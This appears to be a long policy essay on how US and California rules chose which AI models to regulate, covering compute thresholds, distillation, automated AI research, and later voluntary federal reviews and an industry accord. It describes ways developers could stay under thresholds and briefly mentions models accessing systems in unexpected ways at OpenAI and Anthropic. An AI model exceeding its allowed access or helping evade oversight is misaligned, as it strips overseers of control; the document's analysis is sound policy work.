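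Both measures could count reinforcement learning, though it is uncertain whether separate training stages should be added together. A smaller uncertainty is whether to count the operations a model uses to write the outputs it learns from. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters learns from 30 trillion tokens in pre-training, which takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations. In reinforcement learning it writes another 10 trillion tokens and learns from all of them. The learning takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10^25. Writing the tokens takes another 8 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token. Counting those operations raises the total to 1.04 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold. They probably should count, because the model cannot learn from outputs it has not produced, but neither text settles this.

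Distillation creates a much larger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Training a teacher with a trillion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Training a student with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take only 6 × 10^24, or 6% of the threshold.

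Most of SB 1047's duties would not have applied to the student. The bill defined every kind of derivative as a copy of a covered model, and the student is a new model with its own weights. The teacher's protocol would have had to address the risk that someone would use the teacher to create "another covered model", but the student is too small to be one. The developer's general duty to prevent unreasonable risks from the teacher might have covered some of the risks from the student, though a court would have had to read that duty very broadly.

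Counting the compute used to generate the training data would not have put the student over the threshold. If the teacher generated all 20 trillion tokens, that took 4 × 10^25 operations, and the student's total would still be less than half the threshold. BIS's definition of training probably excluded generating the data anyway, because the teacher was not being trained at the time. By contrast, a recital in the European Union's AI Act expressly includes the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by models) in training compute. A sensible rule for distillation would treat a student of any size as a derivative of its teacher, at least when the same company made both.

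Neither measure counted the compute a model uses after training. A company can let an internal model work on a problem for hours instead of seconds, and the model may then solve problems it could not solve before, with no change in its training compute.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they are only a way to select models for closer scrutiny. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), regulators should use them to detect potentially risky models and require notification, then choose precautions based on evaluations and risk assessments. The paper also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures as the technology changes.

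This describes the order quite well. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have had some paperwork to do. SB 1047 would have required more at the first stage, because developers would have needed security, a protocol and a shutdown capability before anyone had tested the model. But the safeguards would have had to match the risk, and a developer whose model turned out to be harmless would have had little more to do than document that, undergo audits and keep its protocol current.

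The defense that a compute threshold is only a first filter works much better for false alarms than for misses. A later test can clear a harmless model, but no later test will be run on a dangerous model that the filter misses. A first filter should therefore be set low and require little of developers. The threshold of 10^26 operations was high even in 2023. That made sense politically and spared BIS many notices, but it was a poor choice for a number that might stay in place for years.

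Federal regulators could have fixed much of this by updating the threshold. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to revise the technical conditions regularly and did not rule out a lower number. California's agency would still have been bound by the $100 million floor, and if it had not adopted a regulation by 2027, the original 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force until it did. Regulators would also have needed accurate compute figures. Outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train Anthropic's models, so a regulator relying on public estimates might have thought in mid-2026 that the threshold was still working.

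### Other ways to choose

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a test based mainly on the developer. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would cover companies that develop models using more than 10^25 operations and each year either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A government agency could review these criteria at least annually. The compute threshold is a tenth of the order's, which fits what Kaplan disclosed six months later.

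Spending has an advantage here because a more efficient algorithm does not reduce it. A company that can train a good model for half the price usually trains a better one or runs more experiments. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That is about $1 billion every nine days, although part of the money pays for serving customers. Anthropic's criteria would clearly cover the company itself today, however few operations it uses to train each model.

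To cover unreleased models, a law must include developers based on their spending as an alternative to revenue. A company that trained powerful systems and sold nothing would have no AI revenue, so a test based only on revenue would exempt the developer that outsiders know least about. A spending threshold would still miss a new company that distills or copies a dangerous model for $50 million, unless it were set low enough to include ordinary startups.

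Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to address. Anthropic suggests that they might eventually replace training costs as the trigger, because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. A model that does not exist yet cannot be tested, but the results from a company's previous model could trigger the duty. If that model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the company's next general-purpose run could automatically require strong security, however much compute it used. A new developer would have no previous model, so the rule would also need a compute or spending threshold. A company might also test its models badly to avoid the duty, which is a reason to have someone else run the tests.

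Pretraining loss is a newer candidate for setting thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. It can also change very fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of OpenAI's measure had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

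Loss has serious problems as a legal trigger. A developer can only forecast it until the model is partly trained. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, so a regulator could not compare OpenAI's figures with another company's without a shared test set that nobody had trained on. Loss also does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

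The order's cluster reports applied to hardware regardless of how its owner used it. A company that kept every run at 9 × 10^25 operations, or its cloud provider, would still have had to report a large cluster. The reports would have covered the location and size of the hardware but not the models. Such reports also become less useful as training gets more efficient, since a cluster half the reportable size can perform 5 × 10^25 operations in the same 29 days. backslashN is therefore pessimistic about international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that the prospects of such agreements depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which seems right.

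California may be moving away from choosing which models to regulate. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Such standards would cover dangerous models of any size. But if they are demanding, they would revive the concern for small companies that led legislators to adopt thresholds. If they are light, the state will still need a way to decide which companies must do more.

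For duties that begin before training, the best available choice is probably a compute threshold around 10^25 combined with a spending test, used only to require notice and basic security. Test results on the company's existing models could then determine which runs need stronger precautions. Kaplan, whose figures greatly weaken the case for the 10^26 threshold, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

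### Finding out which trigger works

Developers already have most of the data needed to compare these options. For each large model of the past three years, they could give an independent body the total training compute, the cost, the company's spending that year, the loss on a shared set of texts, and whether the model learned from a larger one. The body would then run the same dangerous-capability tests on every model and check which trigger would have picked out those with the most dangerous capabilities, using only what the developer knew before training.

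If nearly all dangerous models were above 10^26 operations, the original threshold would deserve more credit than it now gets, and leaving out Anthropic's smaller models would be tolerable. If many were between 10^25 and 10^26, a lower threshold would fix most of the problem for now. If dangerous models were scattered far below 10^25, mainly because of distillation, no compute threshold could cover them without also covering hundreds of harmless models.

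A second study would show how long any answer is likely to last. Researchers could train models with 2023 and 2026 methods at several sizes, from 10^22 to 10^25 operations, and compare the results. If the newer methods helped the small runs almost as much as the large ones, a regulator would need to lower its threshold every year. If most of the gain appeared only in the largest runs, as Davidson's argument suggests it might, a threshold could stay useful for longer. The largest experiments would cost about $14 million each at $2 per chip-hour, so companies would probably have to supply results from runs they had already done.

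## Would either measure have reached automated AI research?

Both measures attached most of their duties to training one large model. Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design, train and improve AI systems, spreads the work over many smaller computations. A developer trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies that write code, start experiments and interpret the results. Running the copies adds nothing to the model's training compute. Many of the experiments are also training runs, but the models are so small that each run falls far below any threshold.

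Automated AI research also has no obvious starting point. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei describing a broad range. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement, and the successor would build the next. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

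### How much of the research AI does now

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, partly because faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of the job. If coding took half of an engineer's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the whole job would take 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 as long, so the engineer would work only about 1.8 times as fast.

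Later figures come closer to measuring research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. At OpenAI, agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers were delegating a different mix of tasks by then, so part of the increase may come from their learning what to delegate.

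OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under the direction of people, who still set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

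The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times its historical rate, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical rate.

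That estimate is fairly uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly in public models and getting harder to measure. But AI is weaker at deciding what to research. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

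AI already does much of the research at leading companies, while people choose most of the goals. Anthropic argues that this is enough for progress to accelerate, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right, so a law that applied only once AI did research without people would miss much of the acceleration.

### A thousand experiments and a successor

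Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only internally. The model runs 1,000 experiments of 10^22 operations each and uses the results to design a successor, which the developer trains with 8 × 10^25 operations. The developer's cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, and a dollar buys 10^18 operations.

| Step | Operations | Time on the cluster | Cost | Above 10^26? |
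|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the first model | 2 × 10^26 | 58 days | $200 million | Yes |
| One experiment | 10^22 | About 4 minutes | $10,000 | No |
| All 1,000 experiments | 10^25 | 3 days | $10 million | No |
| Training the successor | 8 × 10^25 | 23 days | $80 million | No |

Adding the experiments to the successor's training gives only 9 × 10^25 operations, so a rule against splitting up a project would not have brought the project up to the threshold. Also counting the operations the first model uses to do the research would not have been enough. If that model has a trillion active parameters and processes a billion tokens for each experiment, the research adds 2 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.2 × 10^25.

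Experiments this small are realistic. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. At the price in the example, $18,000 buys 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a five-thousandth of the threshold. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

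A successor can be trained with less compute than the first model and still be better, because research makes training more efficient. The successor in the example uses two-fifths of the first model's compute, so training must become 2.5 times as efficient for it to match the first model. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, that takes about six months. Staying below the threshold becomes easier as automated research improves.

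### What the developer would have told the federal government

The executive order would have required the developer to report the first model's training, security and red-team results, as well as the cluster. The order, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), did not expressly require a company to report what it used its model for. It listed four kinds of red-team results, which included self-replication but not the ability to do AI research.

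The executive order might have filled the gap by requiring companies to report their "activities related to training, developing, or producing" dual-use foundation models, including planned activities. Since "developing" is listed alongside "training", it should mean something more, and could plausibly include designing a model. The definition of a dual-use foundation model also had no minimum amount of compute. If the successor could help a novice make a biological weapon, it met the definition whether it was trained with 8 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 operations.

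The order's interim conditions count against this reading, because they set the general threshold at 10^26 operations. A duty to report work on every smaller model would have made that threshold almost pointless for companies with one large model. Even if the broad reading is correct, the developer might have complied by reporting that it was working on a successor, without mentioning that an AI system was designing it.

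BIS could have asked directly how many experiments the first model ran, how much compute they used and who approved them. Its proposed rule, available on AGORA, stated that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, which included activities that raised national security concerns. Questions about the experiments would have suited the Defense Production Act quite well, because the speed at which American companies can produce better models is part of the country's industrial capacity. That link is closer than the one between weapons tests and a tank manufacturer's needs.

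The developer could have replied that, according to the rule's introduction, BIS intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models that met its technical conditions. This would have been a good answer to questions about the successor but a poor one to questions about the first model, because that model met the conditions and information about it includes how the company uses it.

The timing would have been a bigger problem. BIS was to send its questions after a company gave notice of a qualifying training run or cluster. Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and the developer finished training the first model in March, began the automated research in July and trained the successor in October, with no other large runs and no plans for a new cluster. On 15 July and 15 October, it would have emailed BIS to affirm, truthfully, that it had no "applicable activities". BIS could still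 have sent a separate industry survey, but it would have needed a reason to do so.

### What SB 1047 required the protocol to cover

SB 1047 did mention the possibility that one model might help build another. Section 22603(a)(3)(E) of the California Legislature's final text required the protocol a developer wrote before training to describe how its testing procedure addressed the possibility that someone could use a covered model to "make post-training modifications or create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm.

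The successor in the example is not a covered model, because it falls below both the compute and $100 million cost thresholds. But the clause concerned what the first model *could* be used to do. A model that can design a successor with 8 × 10^25 operations can probably design one with 1.2 × 10^26, so the developer would have needed to test for this ability whatever it actually built. For example, it could have given the model a small training program and measured how much faster the model made it. Anthropic runs a test like this on each model it releases. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

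The bill defined "post-training modifications" broadly, as changes to the capabilities of a covered model or derivative by any means, including giving it new tools, with no minimum amount of compute. If the first model wrote software that let its copies work together for weeks, that would have counted. The clause therefore covered slight improvements a model made to itself, but not its creation of a new and possibly more capable model just below the threshold.

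It also required only a description of the testing procedure. It did not itself require a developer whose model easily passed the test to tell anyone immediately or to stop. Any such requirement had to come from the rest of the protocol, the duty of reasonable care, or the duties that began with the model's first real use.

### Whether building a successor counted as training

Those later duties, in section 22603(b), would have applied before a developer used a covered model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model", except legal compliance. Using a covered model to design its successor is clearly related to training, so the dispute would have been over whether "the covered model" meant only the model being used.

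The attorney general could have argued that it did. The sentence begins with a developer "using a covered model", so "the covered model" most naturally means the one in use. When legislators meant a different model, as in the clause about protocols, they wrote "another covered model". The exception was also clearly meant to let developers train and test a model before they had to assess it. A finished model doing research on other models does not need that allowance.

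The developer could reasonably have replied that "the covered model" did not always mean the model doing the work. Section 22603(b) also applied to the use of a covered model derivative, where the phrase would seem to mean the original and not the copy in use. A court could therefore have read the phrase to include any covered model that the developer was training. Developers also routinely use one model to write training data for another or to grade its answers. The developer could have argued that if legislators had wanted a safety assessment before such ordinary work, they would have made that clearer.

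The attorney general had the better argument, especially in this example. The successor was below the threshold, so it was not a covered model on either reading, and training it could not be "the training of the covered model". The developer would have had a stronger claim to the exception if it had planned a successor above 10^26 operations, but that successor would have needed its own protocol before training.

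The exception did cover a model that worked only on itself. If the first model designed its own next round of reinforcement learning, the developer was using it to train that same model, which the text exempted. If the further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, it would have produced a new covered model, and the same dispute over the exception's wording would have arisen again. Below either threshold, a model could have gone through many rounds of improving itself before the developer had to make the assessment.

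If designing the successor triggered section 22603(b), the developer would have had to assess the first model and add safeguards before the research began. The section would also have barred the research if the first model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It is uncertain whether that included harm done by the successor. The bill excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, "including other models", if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to do harm. This suggests that harm could count if the covered model had materially contributed. But designing a model is not quite the same as being combined with it, and a court would have had to read "materially enable" broadly to count the successor's harm.

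The state would have learned of this research late. If the developer first used the model for research on 1 July, its compliance statement would have been due by 31 July. The experiments and the successor's training take about 26 days on the developer's cluster, so in principle it could have finished the successor on 27 July, four days before the statement was due. Real projects take longer because somebody has to examine results and fix failures, but agents are taking over that work too.

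Almost no duties would have applied to the successor. The developer would not have needed a protocol for it or a way to shut it down. A full shutdown would have stopped the first model and its copies, and therefore the research, but not the successor's training. Only the protection for employees who reported an unreasonable risk would clearly have applied to the successor.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

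Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve the capabilities of future models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company calls this an experiment. Its CEO, Amodei, proposes a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

In the example, a 14-day wait would have moved the start of the research from 1 July to 15 July. The successor would have had its own wait if it advanced the frontier, even though its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. This is an advantage over both measures, because the wait depends on what a model can do rather than on its training compute. It also leaves time to test a model before its work affects the next one. SB 1047 required an assessment first but set no minimum time for it.

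Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, have modeled how much a wait would delay automation. They estimate that applying Anthropic's wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. They expect Anthropic's six-week delay to a single pre-training run to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the group thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low. Still, the comparison suggests that the start of pre-training is a poor place to intervene if the aim is to slow automated research.

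The 14-day wait has obvious gaps. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and could improve a model in steps that are each too small to count. Its older models can keep doing research during the wait. The wait also doesn't limit how many experiments the new model runs afterward. Lifland favors a cap on the compute a company uses for AI research, which would address the last two problems.

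### What a better trigger would measure

A law aimed at this activity would first have to count all the computing a company uses for research over a fixed period, including what it uses to run experiments and agents. The data exist, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) tracks the company's use of agents, their cost relative to human labor, and the number of experiments. A threshold of 10^25 operations a month would have covered the developer in the example, however it divided up the work, but it would also have covered a company whose human researchers ran the same experiments.

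To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know how much of the work AI does. The companies' current figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks. Anthropic also weights tasks by the time a person would need, which can make AI's share look larger than its effect on progress. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to the company's software that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them. Claude also produces some of the ratings, and a regulator would want someone else to produce them.

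The speed of progress is closer to what people worry about, but it is hard to measure and known only afterward. Anthropic already checks whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. In a report published in August, it said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9, a company can choose a method that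 keeps its estimate below a legal limit.

A regulator should also ask how much people still control. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than staff can check it, which gives companies a reason to review less. A useful record of the thousand experiments would list who proposed each one, whether a person approved it, how much compute it used, and whether its results influenced the successor. A regulator would have much less reason to intervene if people had approved every experiment and understood why the successor worked than if they had read only a summary at the end.

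The most practical trigger is probably the first use of a new frontier model for research on other models. A company knows when that happens and cannot avoid the trigger by dividing its compute into smaller runs. SB 1047 came close to using this trigger, and legislators could have settled the main ambiguity by limiting the exception to the training of "that same model". Companies could then have included the measurements of compute, AI's share of the work and human review in regular reports.

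Covering the successor is harder. A law could extend the first model's duties to any model it did much of the work of designing, but because AI writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic, that might include all thousand small models in the experiments. A better rule would apply the duties only when the developer starts using one of those models for other work or decides to release it, and would require basic security earlier for any successor the developer expects to match the first model.

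## What the federal government could see after the order was revoked

Companies' duty to report their training runs to the federal government ended when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Since then, federal officials have learned about unreleased models mainly when developers agreed to show them. The Trump administration has arranged tests by the Commerce Department, a review of up to 30 days before release, and an accord on companies' internal controls, all of them voluntary. These arrangements can let officials examine a finished model much more closely than BIS's reports would have, but their public terms don't require a company to disclose that it plans to train one.

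### What ended on 20 January 2025

Executive Order 14148 revoked 78 executive actions, including Biden's AI order. Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" in the opening section but did not mention AI there. He told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate".

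Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It told the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order, according to the text in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

Neither order mentioned the January 2024 survey, BIS's proposed rule or the answers companies had already sent in. The survey's 30-day deadline had passed long before, so the main effect of the revocation was to end Commerce's instructions to keep collecting reports. The proposed rule had never bound anyone, and BIS did not issue a final version.

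BIS does not appear to have announced what it did with the companies' answers. It probably kept them, because federal agencies generally cannot destroy records without authorization. The DPA's confidentiality rule would still protect them, since it comes from the statute rather than Biden's order. But the answers describe companies' plans and hardware in 2024, so an official would learn little from them about the models now in training.

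The administration's stated reasons were general. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Executive Order 14179 as aiming "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". In an order signed that month, Trump wrote that the country refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

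These reasons are a weak case against the reporting duty in particular, because quarterly reports would have cost very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that companies spend on a model. Mehra argued that the reports were only a first step toward heavier rules. That is a reason to oppose the heavier rules, but it may also explain why the administration did not keep the reporting duty, the part of section 4.2 that cost companies least.

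### Testing by the Commerce Department

The oldest voluntary channel began in August 2024, before the revocation, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that Wccftech described as the first of their kind. The agreements gave NIST access to the companies' major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Revoking Biden's order did not by itself end them, because they depended on the companies' consent.

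Google, Microsoft and xAI made a similar agreement with the Trump administration in May 2026. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that they would share early versions of their models so that the government could assess the models' capabilities and security before release. An early version might still be in training, so officials could sometimes test a model while its developer still had time to change it. But the published descriptions of both sets of agreements refer to models intended for public release, so a company could probably keep a purely internal model out of the tests without violating its agreement.

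The office that runs the tests has changed its name twice. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by the time of the May agreements. In September, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

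CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The story contrasts this with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its data and sets national standards. When CAISSI finds a problem, the public now learns of it only if the company or another part of the government chooses to disclose it.

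CAISSI's reporting line has also become less clear. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders could judge if the center resumed publishing its results.

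### The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409

By June 2026 the Trump administration wanted to see powerful models earlier. Michael Klare of Arms Control Today, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), describes this as a turn away from the relatively free hand it had first given companies. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

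Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development was a covered frontier model
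- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The NSA can designate a model for its capabilities even if training took far fewer than 10^26 operations, but only after the developer has trained at least part of it and chosen to ask. If the benchmark is secret, developers can't fully check in advance whether a planned model will qualify, although the order lets agencies share assessments with them "as appropriate".

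The order covers a much narrower range of dangers than Biden's did. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or deceive the people supervising it, would not be a covered frontier model unless it also had advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack.

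The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which is normally before a public release. The government can therefore examine the model before anyone else outside the company, but the order doesn't limit how long the company's own staff can use it first.

Several agencies share the results. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, in consultation with Commerce and White House officials. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the Treasury is fairly new to AI and that there is little public information about which of its offices would do the work. Companies that take part may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results", according to the Congressional Research Service. The answers would give officials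 some of the information that Biden's order required companies to report.

It also warns that attackers might target federal systems holding sensitive details of models, as critics had warned about BIS's rule. The new order at least requires access to come with cybersecurity protections and safeguards against untrustworthy insiders.

A separate memorandum, which Trump signed on 5 June, directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI against theft. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the aim as guarding frontier models from foreign adversaries. The help could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. This could protect a model's weights better than a report to BIS, because NSA specialists may find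 weaknesses that a company has missed. But a company can decline the help, and officials may then never learn how well it guards its weights.

### The unpublished framework and the claim that it is a license

The administration has not published the framework that section 3 called for. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

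On 9 September, 28 organizations asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but asked for the standards, requirements and structure to be made public. The signers included the progressive Center for American Progress, the conservative Americans for Prosperity, and the R Street Institute, which had urged Newsom to consider vetoing SB 1047. The signers worried that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that priority access gave the government "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public".

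Conner (2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. It was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The order's text counts against this description. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But that provision limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves agencies' other legal powers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may think it unwise to release a similar model without showing it to the government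 first.

The government is also an important customer. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that War Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use. Seven other companies signed agreements with the Pentagon covering their AI models. The dispute shows that refusing the government can be expensive, but because it was about military use, it does not show that officials would punish a company for refusing a safety review.

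Calling the framework "voluntary" therefore probably understates the pressure on a large developer, but there is not enough public evidence to call it a license. The best evidence would come from a company that declined the review and released a covered model anyway. The framework would be voluntary in practice if the company suffered no consequences, while Conner's description would be right if officials blocked the release or canceled the company's contracts. In either case, the government would have leverage mostly at release, so a company could still train a model and use it internally.

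### The September accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord on safety practices with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models, did not sign. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

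The accord has four layers: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is voluntary but "morally binding" and allows for later federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start" and said company boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

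The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the administration's side. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that should end around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last two subjects cover dangers that Biden's order addressed and Executive Order 14409 largely leaves out.

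The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out. By 31 December 2026, each company will:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

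The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Models accessed systems in unexpected ways in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If companies apply the controls to every model they run, the accord will cover training, testing and internal use more directly than the testing agreements or the 30-day review.

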